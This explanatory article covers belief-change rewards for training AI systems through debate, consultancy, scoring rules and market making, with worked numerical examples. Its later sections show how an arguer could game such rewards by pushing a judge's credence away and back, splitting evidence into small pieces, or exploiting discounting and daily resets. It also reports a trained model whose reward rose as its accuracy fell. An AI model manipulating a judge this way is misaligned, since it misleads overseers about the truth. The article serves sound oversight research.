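# Rewarding AI for changing a judge's beliefs: temporary manipulation and how to resist it

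## Why an overseer might pay an AI for changing a judge's mind

A belief-change reward is a score used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, based on how much the system changes a judge's belief in a claim. The system argues about the claim in front of the judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge states a credence, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that they give to the claim. The further the system's arguments move this credence, the higher the score. The training algorithm uses the score to make some behaviour more frequent and other behaviour rarer.

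Overseers, the people responsible for the training, might reward an AI for changing a judge's beliefs because they have no answer key for many questions, and a judge who has heard the arguments is the best substitute they can find. But the judge's credence can change for bad reasons, and it can change back an hour or a day after the AI has received its reward.

### Judges in place of an answer key

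*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. Humans can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and the AI learns them by imitation. Humans can't perform other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can easily recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, humans can't reliably assess the AI's answer even with an explanation, because its flaws can be too subtle to spot.

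Much of what people now want from AI belongs to that last group. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that for creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, developers rely largely on ratings from human experts or language models. Human ratings are expensive and slow to collect, while language models are easier to fool. A rater does more harm by approving a bad answer than by rejecting a good one because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, approval teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward.

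Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model through a long training run on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. They kept the answer key out of the training and used it only to measure accuracy. When a single AI wrote solutions for the judge, its reward kept rising after the accuracy of its answers had begun to fall. Training pressure alone was enough to make the judge's verdicts track the truth less and less. The judge voted immediately, so the experiment didn't test whether more time would have changed its verdicts.

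### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed to help the judge by giving the AI an opponent. In their version of debate, two AI agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

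Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge swings to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge swings back. Irving and colleagues end the game when one agent resigns because it no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind. They do not end it when the judge feels sure, since the judge felt sure at several points and was wrong at some of them. A *reading* is a recording of the judge's credence that is used for the reward. A reading taken straight after Alice's remark about the passport would have rewarded her for a belief that Bob's next sentence overturned.

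An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, suggests why an opponent might help so much. Suppose a judge can do only an amount of computing that is polynomial in the size of the question. Working alone, it can answer the questions in the class called P. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence it can check, it can answer those in NP. If it referees a debate between two perfect players, it can answer those in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. In Go, for example, a beginner cannot tell whether a professional's move is the best one, but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Human judges have prejudices and get tired, and the theorem doesn't account for either.

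The machine experiment in *AI safety via debate* used images instead of language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, taking turns revealing single pixels. When shown six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of images if the other had to commit to one false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it did not. Neither program could fake a pixel, so the experiment tests whether an opponent can make up for selective evidence. It does not test invented evidence, flattery or most of what people mean by persuasion.

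To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues to the judge and answers questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both with people. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they hadn't read. The experts had read it and could reveal short quotations. In debate, each expert defended one of the answers, while in consultancy the lone expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, replaced the human experts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

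In that experiment, the judge stated a credence at every turn, and each debater's score depended on the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. This comes very close to rewarding debaters for changing the judge's beliefs. Eight years after the original proposal, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

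### Buying the truth from a liar

The researcher Katja Grace also arrived at the idea of paying for belief change, through a problem that didn't involve AI. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace imagines a client with a yes-or-no question, such as whether open borders would destroy America, and an expert with a lot of evidence on it. The client can verify any evidence the expert shows, but cannot tell what the expert withholds. The expert could probably make a case for either side by choosing what to show. The client also cannot pay extra for the truth, because the client doesn't know what it is.

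Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time the client changes their mind within a set period. Suppose that all the evidence together supports "yes", but the expert stops talking while the client believes "no". The expert could have earned one more payment by showing the rest of the evidence, which would have changed the client's mind to "yes". So an expert who wants as much money as possible will never stop while the client believes the wrong conclusion.

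A small example shows how much this argument delivers. The client starts at "no" and each change of mind costs $100. Document A suggests "yes", document B outweighs it and suggests "no", and document C settles the matter for "yes". An expert who opens with C earns $100. An expert who shows A, then B, then C earns $300 and takes the client through an extra spell of false belief on the way. Both clients finish in the right place. Grace's argument concerns where the client ends up, and it permits, even rewards, detours. It also needs there to be time for that last change of mind. (Whether the expert could earn still more by selling information in small pieces is a separate objection.)

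Grace thinks the scheme needs only some probability that the client will change their mind on seeing all the evidence. That seems to be enough to give the expert an incentive to keep talking. But the "correct conclusion" in the argument is the one the client draws from the full evidence. A client who misreads that evidence will end up with a stable false belief, and nobody will be paid to correct it.

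The client can cheat too, by listening to everything and then refusing to admit a change of mind. Grace proposes tying the client's stated belief to a commitment. If the question bears on a decision, the client promises in advance to act on the belief they state when the period ends. Otherwise, the client can promise to bet on that belief. A client who denies a change of mind then has to act or bet against their own judgement. Grace adds that the scheme seems to work even for questions about what one ought to do, and that the expert does not seem to need to share or understand the client's values.

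On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a similar scheme called the *Future Fund Worldview Prize*. It published its own probabilities about the future of AI and offered $500,000 for analysis that moved one of them past a threshold. For instance, it gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to replace human labour in every field, would arrive by 2043, and would pay for a move to 10% or 45%. A move below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The organisers saw that entrants might not trust them to admit a mistake, the same problem as with Grace's cheating client, so they appointed an outside panel of forecasters with good track records who could recommend prizes of their own. Because paying for change favours people who disagree with the judge, they also offered a smaller prize that people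 who agreed could win. FTX then filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, so the contest never showed whether the incentive worked.

### Markets, settlement and scoring rules

The Future Fund defined its probabilities as betting odds it considered fair, and a prediction market produces such odds from many people's trades. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 75% likely expects to gain 15 cents on each contract they buy, and their buying pushes the price up. People therefore read the price as a rough collective estimate of the event's probability. A trader who moves the price towards the truth tends to profit, much as Grace's expert profits by supplying evidence that changes the client's mind.

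A contract settles when the value that determines its payout is fixed. An election contract settles on the official result, so a trader who has pushed the price of a losing candidate to 90 cents ends up with worthless contracts. Other contracts settle on a price, such as the closing price of a share, so anyone who can move that price at the right moment can change the payout. A reward based on a judge's credence resembles the second kind, because no official result ever arrives and the settlement value is the judge's credence at the reading.

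A proper scoring rule rewards probability forecasts so that a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief. A common example is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever turned out to be true. If a forecaster believes a claim with probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score, using base-2 logarithms, of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.88, which is the highest it can expect. Reporting 0.5 gives −1, and reporting 0.9 gives about −1.10 because the score is very low if the claim turns out to be false.

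Michael and colleagues used this formula to score both the judge and the debaters. They scored the judge on the log of the judge's credence in the correct answer, which is a proper scoring rule and so rewards honest reporting. They scored each debater on the log of the judge's credence in *that debater's* answer. A debater who raises this credence from 0.5 to 0.8 improves from −1 to about −0.32 whether or not the answer is true. The rule doesn't guarantee honesty from debaters because they aren't forecasting anything, so any pressure towards the truth has to come from the opponent and the judge's good sense. Market making, another training protocol, rewards one model for arguments that change a second model's prediction of the judge's final view.

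### Temporary manipulation and lasting error

A *push* is an argument that an AI makes to move a judge's credence at a reading, regardless of the truth. Pushes can leave the judge wrong in two ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A salesperson tells a customer that most washing machines break within three years and that tonight is the last chance to buy the extended warranty. The customer's credence that the warranty is worth its price rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The next morning, the customer looks up how often the machine fails, and their credence falls to 0.25. This is an example of temporary manipulation, where the effect on a judge's beliefs fades, or the judge corrects it, given more time or evidence.

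Suppose a used-car seller winds back the odometer and forges a service book to match. The buyer's credence that the car has done fewer than 60,000 kilometres rises to 0.9, and is still 0.9 after a night's sleep and after a year's driving. This is a lasting error, a false belief that persists despite further time and the evidence the judge actually gets.

If the salesperson were paid for the change in credence, they would be paid for a movement of 0.6 if it were measured at the till, but only 0.05 if it were measured the next morning. The car seller would be paid the same at either time, because the buyer's error lasts. Changing when the credence is measured can help only if the credence differs between the two times. A mechanic's inspection would show that the odometer is wrong, but the new evidence would correct the error, and measuring later would only allow time for that evidence to arrive.

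Some lasting errors are ones the judge already held before the AI said anything. *AI safety via debate* describes an agent that opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. This raises the question of whether any reply could change the judge's mind, since people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe rather than by whether the logic holds. The paper suggests remedies including a majority vote among several judges and extra weight for people who judge better. Both change who does the judging but not when it happens.

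There is some evidence that judges stop debates too early. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, 33% of judges' mistakes came when the judge ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching answers, before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Judges had a reason to hurry, because they lost 0.05 points for each extra round. Some of these mistakes were probably temporary, and one more round would have corrected them. We don't know how many, because judges were shown the correct answer once they had settled on one, so nobody could observe what they would have come to believe on their own.

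## How belief-change rewards are calculated

A judge states a credence p_0 before the first argument, p_1 after it, and so on up to p_T after the last argument. An overseer then converts these credences into a reward for whichever AI made the arguments. Researchers have used or proposed four main rules for this. The choice of rule matters most when an argument's effect soon wears off, because the rewards then differ in size and even in sign.

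Suppose a judge's credence starts at 0.5 (p_0), rises to 0.9 (p_1) after one argument and falls to a final value of 0.6 (p_2) after the next.

### Four rules applied to one judge

The absolute-change rule adds up every movement, whatever its direction:

|p_1 − p_0| + |p_2 − p_1| + … + |p_T − p_{T−1}|

The judge in the example moved by 0.4 and then by 0.3, so the reward is 0.7. Grace's payment for each change of mind is a coarse version of this rule that counts only switches between "yes" and "no". The overseer doesn't need to know the answer or tell the arguer which side to take.

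Under the signed-change rule, the overseer assigns the arguer a side and rewards net movement in the judge's belief towards it. An arguer for "yes" receives p_T − p_0, which is 0.1 in the example, and an arguer for "no" receives −0.1.

The final-verdict rule does not depend on the judge's starting belief. The arguer for "yes" receives p_T and its opponent receives 1 − p_T, so when p_T is 0.6 they get 0.6 and 0.4. If the judge has to answer with a bare "yes" or "no", the rewards become 1 and 0 and no longer reflect the judge's remaining doubt.

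The scoring-gain rule rewards the arguer for making the judge's credence more accurate. The overseer applies a proper scoring rule to the judge's first credence, p_0, and last credence, p_T, and the reward is the last score minus the first. With the log score in base 2, the arguer receives log₂(p_T) − log₂(p_0) if the claim is true, and log₂(1 − p_T) − log₂(1 − p_0) if it is false. An overseer who doesn't know whether the claim is true can use a later, better-informed credence, q, instead. A credence p then scores q × log₂(p) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q.

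The table splits each reward between the two arguments. In its last row, q is the judge's own final credence.

| Rule | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Signed change, "yes" side | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Final verdict, "yes" side | – | – | 0.6 |
| Scoring gain, claim true | 0.848 | −0.585 | 0.263 |
| Scoring gain, claim false | −2.322 | 2.000 | −0.322 |
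| Scoring gain, q = 0.6 | −0.420 | 0.449 | 0.029 |

The middle credence cancels out of the signed-change and scoring-gain totals. If the judge had passed through 0.99 instead of 0.9 on the way to 0.6, those totals would be the same, but the absolute-change total would be larger. The cancelling only helps if a single arguer receives the whole total and cares about all of it. If two AIs made the two arguments, or if one AI is myopic and optimises only its current step, the push to 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4 under both the absolute-change and signed-change rules, even though the next argument reversed most of it. When the same push is scored against the judge's final credence, its reward is −0.420.

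### The rules in use

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used signed change to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger one, Qwen3-14B, in scenarios about healthcare, money, work, education and personal relationships. After each turn, they asked the larger model three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They asked these in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded, so the questions couldn't affect the dialogue. The belief score B_t was the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions, so it ranged from −1 to 1. The smaller model earned (B_t − B_{t−1})/2 for each turn, and these rewards add up to (B_T − B_0)/2 over the conversation.

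They rewarded the change in belief because rewarding the final level would have given the persuader credit for receptiveness it hadn't created. Within a single scenario, though, the starting belief B_0 is the same for every attempt, so subtracting it doesn't change which attempt scores best. Likewise, for a given question and a given starting credence p_0, the signed change in a judge's credence ranks arguments in the same order as the final credence does. The practical advantage of signed change is that the overseer can reward it after each turn, so the training algorithm can credit the turns that helped.

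Liu and colleagues combined the belief-change reward with a terminal reward, which ran from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection and was adjusted by another model's rating of the persuader's strategy. With a weight of 0.5 on belief change, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best version without the belief term won it in 35.8%, the best version with a weight of 1 in 30.0%, and a persuader trained only on belief change in 19.2%. The persuaders with weights of 0.5 and 1 both moved the belief score to an average of 0.67, despite their different acceptance rates. The score was nearly the same for full and conditional acceptance, so a persuader could raise it without obtaining a commitment. The scenarios had a goal for the persuader to pursue but no true answer to find, so the results don't show whether the persuaded model came to believe anything true.

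In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) gave a reward of this kind once, at the end of the conversation. The reward was the listener's final stance on a seven-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support, minus a benchmark computed from the listener's starting beliefs. Training raised a small Llama model's average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 points to 0.38. Against a Mistral model not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. The reward again did not depend on whether the claim was true.

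Cheng and You built on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a listener who knows the sender's strategy and updates by the rules of probability. The sender can't move such a listener in a predictable direction, because the listener's average credence after the message must equal the credence before it. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and knows that an advocate will produce a favourable document whenever one exists. If the document turns up 60% of the time and raises the judge's credence to 0.7, its absence must lower it to 0.2, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The advocate's average signed change is therefore zero. The average absolute change is 0.24, and the average gain in log score against the truth is about 0.18, so those two rules still reward the advocate for being informative. An arguer that keeps earning signed change has either argued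 for answers the judge initially underrated or found a judge who doesn't allow for its motives.

Scoring gain is easiest to use where an answer key exists. *CIGPO* (2026) trains agents to read evidence over several turns, using a frozen copy of a model somewhat like a judge. The reward for each piece of evidence is the increase in the log probability that the frozen model gives to the true answer, and the last turn earns a separate reward for the answer itself. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also rewards rising belief in the correct answer, but it sets negative rewards to zero so that the agent isn't penalized for a temporary loss of confidence. If the claim in the example is true, clipping plain differences in the same way would raise the reward from 0.1 to 0.4. Clipping may suit an agent that has to become less confident at times while it explores. But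 if a judge's credence rose, fell and rose again, clipping would reward the agent twice for the same increase.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, 2023) uses a later belief in place of the truth for questions without an answer key. Forecasters report probabilities one after another, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The mechanism then scores all but a few of them against the last forecast, using the formula with q given above. The last forecaster has the most information, having seen every earlier forecast. Srinivasan proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning a forecaster who believes the others are honest does best by being honest too. The proof concerns agents who only report numbers. An AI that argues can also influence the belief it is scored against, which makes the reference much harder to choose well.

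Most current debate training rewards the final verdict, not each shift in the judge's belief. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge read the solution and the critique and then voted eight times. The solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r, so a vote of six to two for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a longer version, the solver could answer the critique, and the rebuttal earned the same reward as the original solution. The judge voted only after the whole exchange, so there was no intermediate belief p_1 to reward. To learn how much a turn mattered, the training procedure picked one at random, kept everything before it and generated several alternatives, each leading to its own verdict.

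Elasky and colleagues also had the judge give a single verdict, correct or incorrect, at the end. They tested whether such verdicts would make good training rewards but did not train on them. Their critic was free to agree with the proposer, so both could win or both could lose. Michael and colleagues scored human debaters on the judge's final credence, a finer-grained version of the same idea. Under all of these schemes, a shift in the judge's belief earns nothing if the other side reverses it before the verdict, while a shift made in the last speech counts in full.

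### Market making step by step

Market making rewards every shift in a forecast of the judge's view, rather than shifts in the view itself. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed training two models together, a predictor (called M in the post) and an arguer (called Adv). For a yes-or-no question, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The predictor reads the question and outputs p_0, the probability that the judge will say "yes" at the end of the whole procedure.
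2. The arguer reads the question too and can consult the predictor, on this question or on others. It writes the argument that it expects to move the prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the question together with that argument and outputs a new prediction, p_1.
4. The arguer and predictor keep taking turns, with each new argument added to the text, until the predictions stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
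5. The judge reads the question and all the arguments and states a final credence, q.

The judge speaks only once, so p_0, p_1 and the rest are now predictions where they were previously the judge's own credences. The training algorithm tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible for each model. The predictor's loss at step t is

−q log(p_t) − (1 − q) log(1 − p_t)

This is the log score against a later belief, with its sign reversed. The predictor does best when it reports the credence it expects the judge to end up with. The arguer's loss at step t is

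−|p_{t+1} − p_t|

so a movement of 0.4 gives a loss of −0.4, which amounts to a reward of 0.4. The last argument has no later prediction to compare with. For that step, the overseer can either use the judge's credence q or run the predictor once more.

After training, the overseer discards the arguer and deploys only the predictor. A user asks a question and gets an estimate of what the judge would think after hearing the arguments, without anyone having to produce them. Hubinger expected the arguer to be of little use by then, because its training target changes whenever the predictor improves.

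The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can change the probability of an event as well as bet on it. At a price of 50 cents, $10 buys 20 "yes" contracts. If the trader raises the probability to 0.9, those contracts have an expected value of $18. At a price of 90 cents, "no" contracts cost 10 cents, so $10 buys 100 of them, and lowering the probability to 0.6 raises their expected value to $40. In general, a trader who has a budget B and can move the probability from p to r has an expected return of B times the larger of r/p and (1 − r)/(1 − p). The absolute difference in the arguer's loss is a simplified version of this payoff. If the price doesn't change with such a trader present, the trader has no remaining action that would move it. Here the event is the judge's final answer and the actions are arguments, so a stable prediction should be what the judge would believe after every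 argument worth hearing.

What the predictor learns depends on when the loop stops. Hubinger meant it to run until the predictions converge. One reader pointed out that if training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's view after that many rounds, which could be nearly arbitrary if the judge's view is still far from settled. The reader's example was an educated person in 1690 asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger agreed that nobody could predict how a trained predictor would handle a question that takes much longer to settle than any in its training.

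### Why the predictor should ignore a push that it expects to be undone

Early in training, misleading arguments can easily move the predictor. Suppose the arguer uses one to move it from 0.5 to 0.9, then brings it down to 0.6 by explaining what was wrong. The arguer earns 0.4 for the first change and 0.3 for the second. The judge reads both arguments and settles on 0.6. In base-2 logarithms, the predictor's losses for 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 are 1.000, 1.420 and 0.971, so its loss after the misleading argument would have been lower if it had stayed at 0.5.

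Training therefore pushes the predictor towards a prediction of 0.6 as soon as it reads the misleading argument. The argument then moves the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.6, for a reward of 0.1. Further training pushes the opening prediction to 0.6 as well, and the reward for the argument falls to zero. The predictor only has to learn that judges who see this sort of argument usually see a good reply later. It can do this without working out why the argument is wrong.

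The more reliably the reply arrives, the more of the reward disappears. If the reply appears in three conversations out of four, and the judge finishes at 0.6 with it and 0.9 without it, the best prediction after reading the misleading argument is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.675. Part of the argument's effect remains in that prediction, and a predictor that still starts from 0.5 would reward the arguer for it.

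The arguer's reward doesn't penalize a shift that doesn't last, so all the resistance to temporary manipulation has to come from the predictor's training on q. This is clearest in the version of market making for open-ended questions, where the predictor gives a probability to every answer the judge might write. The arguer's reward is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new prediction and the old one, a standard measure of how badly the old prediction forecasts the new one. This equals the scoring gain with the next prediction as the reference. For the move from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.531, compared with −0.420 when the reference is the final credence of 0.6.

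Hubinger suggested cross-examination to make refutations more reliable. The overseer stores a copy of the arguer from the time of each argument. At the next step, the arguer can question that copy, look for contradictions, or inspect its internals for signs that it was lying. If a lie moved the predictor from 0.5 to 0.9, exposing it would move the predictor back to about 0.5 and earn another 0.4, so the same model would be rewarded for both the lie and its exposure. As the predictor learns that lies are always exposed, it stops responding to them, and neither lying nor exposing lies earns a reward. The suggestion relies on tools that can detect a model's intent to deceive.

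### Whether the refutation fits in the transcript

The researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the procedure would settle on the truth. In the discussion under the post, Shah imagined a judge who wants to know the sum of 100 numbers, which is about 1,000. The arguer picks two of the largest, 20 and 30, but claims to have picked them at random and concludes that the total must be near 2,500. The arguer has a reason to say this if it moves the judge's estimate at all.

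Hubinger replied that a temporarily convincing argument isn't a problem if some other argument would undo it, because in the limit of training the predictor will have learned how the exchange ends and the misleading argument will earn no reward. Shah answered that this holds only if the whole exchange fits in the transcript. If a refutation takes a thousand steps and the judge reads only ten, the judge won't be corrected, and a predictor trained on that judge's answers will learn to reproduce the uncorrected view.

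Shah illustrated the point with coins. A judge wants to know how many of a large number of coins landed heads but can look at only one at a time, and counts half of the unseen coins as heads. The arguer reveals one random coin per turn. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 700 of them heads, and the transcript has room for ten. On average the judge will see seven heads and three tails and estimate 7 + 990/2, which is 502. The predictor can see all the coins, but training rewards it for predicting about 502. Each new coin also shifts the judge's estimate by half a coin in a direction the predictor can't foresee, so the arguer keeps earning rewards and the predictions don't settle. The judge ends up wrong even though nobody says anything false, because the transcript is too short to show all the coins.

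Shah returned to the complexity analogy, in which debate can solve problems in PSPACE, and argued that market making can solve only those in NP. If each statement may mention only two numbers and their sum, debate can add up 1,024 numbers in about ten rounds. One side states the totals of the two halves, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this on smaller and smaller pieces. A market-making judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the judge needs roughly a thousand statements.

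Hubinger responded by letting arguments cite the predictor's own answers. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument: that the sum of a one-number list is that number, and that the sum of a longer list is the total of the predictor's answers for its two halves. If no such argument can change the predictor's answers, they must be right for single numbers, therefore for pairs, then for lists of four, and so on. A short citation can then replace a long refutation. Similarly, an arguer could dismiss a misleading argument by citing the predictor's prediction that the judge will reject it.

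Shah objected that the judge now has to trust the predictor on questions the judge can't check, during the training meant to make the predictor trustworthy. An arguer could support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then support that answer by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Adding up a list avoids this circularity because each citation concerns a shorter list, but it is hard to say what a "shorter" question would be for a question about economic policy. Hubinger thought a judge could in principle always insist on simpler sub-questions, but Shah doubted that people could do so in practice. Both said they wanted to see experiments.

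The discussion raised two further difficulties. An argument might stop the judge from reading on, for example by persuading them to leave the room, so that even a short refutation would not reach them. Hubinger also admitted that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one even after the judge has heard every counterargument. A perfectly trained predictor would then accurately predict the judge's lasting false belief.

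### What researchers have built

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents a toy version of market making in a notebook written for a course on AI alignment. It shows that language models with downloadable weights can act as predictor and arguer. The notebook omits reinforcement learning and does not update the models' weights, so neither model learns from its losses. Holmes says the work does not evaluate whether the proposal is effective.

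Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger study of 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama families. The same model played both "market maker" and "trader". The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then wrote an argument intended to move that probability as far as possible, and the market maker answered again after seeing all the trader's arguments so far. The loop ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last answers. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgement (ETHICS).

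| Average gain in accuracy (%) | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.74 | 6.08 | 5.00 |
| Scruples | 1.19 | 6.05 | 1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 0.99 | 6.67 | 0.89 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | 1.77 | 6.05 | 0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.00 | 9.99 | −0.86 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA comes almost entirely from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 16.96 while the other three averaged about 1. The larger of two open-weight GPT models got worse on four of five tests. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though debate sometimes produced the larger improvement over its own starting point. The baseline is the market maker's first answer, so some of the gain may come from the chance to think again, which doesn't require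 a trader.

Gho and colleagues' experiment differs greatly from Hubinger's proposal. They did not train any models or give any rewards, and the trader tried to move the probability because it was prompted to. There was also no separate judge. The market maker estimated the answer to the question, whereas Hubinger's predictor forecasts what a judge will conclude, and comparing its forecasts with the judge's final credence should teach it to discount short-lived pushes. In the sample prompt, the trader saw the market maker's current claim and reasoning but not the earlier arguments. The stopping rule is also loose enough to count probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 as an equilibrium, although the answer has switched from "no" to "yes".

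The trader's instructions also limited it to one sentence and told it not to make anything up. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and list resistance to deceptive traders as unexplored. Neither implementation involves learning, so neither can show whether an arguer stops making misleading arguments once the predictor has learned to expect the reply.

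## How a temporary change of belief can earn reward

In market making, a misleading argument stops earning reward once the predictor has learned to expect the reply to it. Other belief-change rewards have no predictor, so whether a short-lived change of belief earns reward depends only on the formula. Arithmetic is enough to find where each formula gives too much reward. An arguer can exploit these flaws by moving a judge away from a belief and back again, releasing evidence in small pieces, or falling silent while the judge is still wrong.

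### Moving a judge away and back

Suppose an arguer moves a judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.9 and then back to 0.5. Under the absolute-change rule, the arguer earns 0.4 for each movement, or 0.8 in all, even though the judge ends with the same belief it started with. Ten such round trips would earn 8, while moving the judge straight from 0.5 to certainty would earn only 0.5.

The signed-change rule pays nothing for the round trip, because the second movement costs the arguer as much as the first one earned. The same is true of a path of any length:

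(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p_0

Each credence between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. This is called a telescoping sum. Similarly, a hiker's net height gain depends only on where the hike starts and ends, while the total number of metres climbed and descended grows with every detour. Scoring gain also telescopes, so of the four rules, only absolute change rewards moving the judge's credence away and then back.

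The rewards for the push and the reversal cancel only if the training algorithm weights them equally. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying by γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the arguer gains 0.4 for the push and loses only 0.36 for the reversal. An overseer can fix this by giving a reward of γp_t − p_{t−1} at each step. The discounted total is then γ^T p_T − p_0, which doesn't depend on the intermediate credences.

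The reversal also has to happen between two readings that the overseer compares, or it won't reduce the arguer's reward. Suppose the arguer talks to the same judge every day, pushes the credence from 0.5 to 0.9 each time, and the effect wears off overnight. If the overseer takes a fresh starting credence every morning, the arguer earns 0.4 a day, or 4 after ten days. The sum telescopes within each day, but it leaves out the overnight drops. To count those drops against the arguer, the overseer would have to use each evening's credence as the next day's starting point.

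Under the absolute-change rule, an arguer can earn reward even if the judge doesn't change its mind. A judge may report slightly different credences for the same belief when asked twice. If these errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, two successive reports differ by about 0.056 on average. An arguer who says nothing of substance for twenty turns would earn about 1.1, more than twice the reward for moving a judge straight from 0.5 to certainty. Under signed change, only the errors in the first and last reports affect the reward, and their effect averages out to zero.

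A judge that updates by the rules of probability and allows for the arguer's motives would rarely move from a credence of 0.5 to 0.9 and back, because its average future credence must equal its present one. Starting from 0.5, it can reach 0.9 in at most five cases out of nine, or its average would be above 0.5. From 0.9, it can fall back to 0.5 in at most one case out of five, or its average would be below 0.9 even if it reached 1 in all other cases. The whole trip can therefore happen at most one time in nine, and two trips in a row at most one time in 81. A judge that keeps going back and forth is probably taking each argument at face value and forgetting that the same arguer will speak again.

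### Releasing evidence in small pieces

Even a perfectly rational judge can't avoid small reversals in its credence, and an arguer can cause more of them by splitting its evidence into smaller pieces. Suppose a rational judge starts with a credence of 0.5 and receives pieces of evidence that each move it up or down by s, until it reaches 0 or 1. Because the judge is rational, each piece must be equally likely to move its credence up or down.

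The judge's credence then follows a random walk. Each piece adds s² to the expected squared distance from the starting point. The walk ends at a distance of 0.5, so the expected number of pieces, n, satisfies n × s² = 0.5² = 0.25, which gives n = 1/(4s²). Each piece moves the credence by s, so the expected total absolute movement is n × s = 1/(4s).

| Step size s | Expected number of pieces | Absolute movement | Squared movement | Switches between "yes" and "no" |
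|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.5 |

Under the absolute-change rule, halving the size of the pieces doubles the expected reward, with no upper limit. The arguer tells no lies and the judge always ends up certain and correct, but the judge spends much longer being wrong along the way. With pieces of 0.1 or 0.05, a quarter of the judges who finish at 1 have been at 0.2 or lower at some point, whereas they would have gone straight to 1 if they had seen all the evidence at once.

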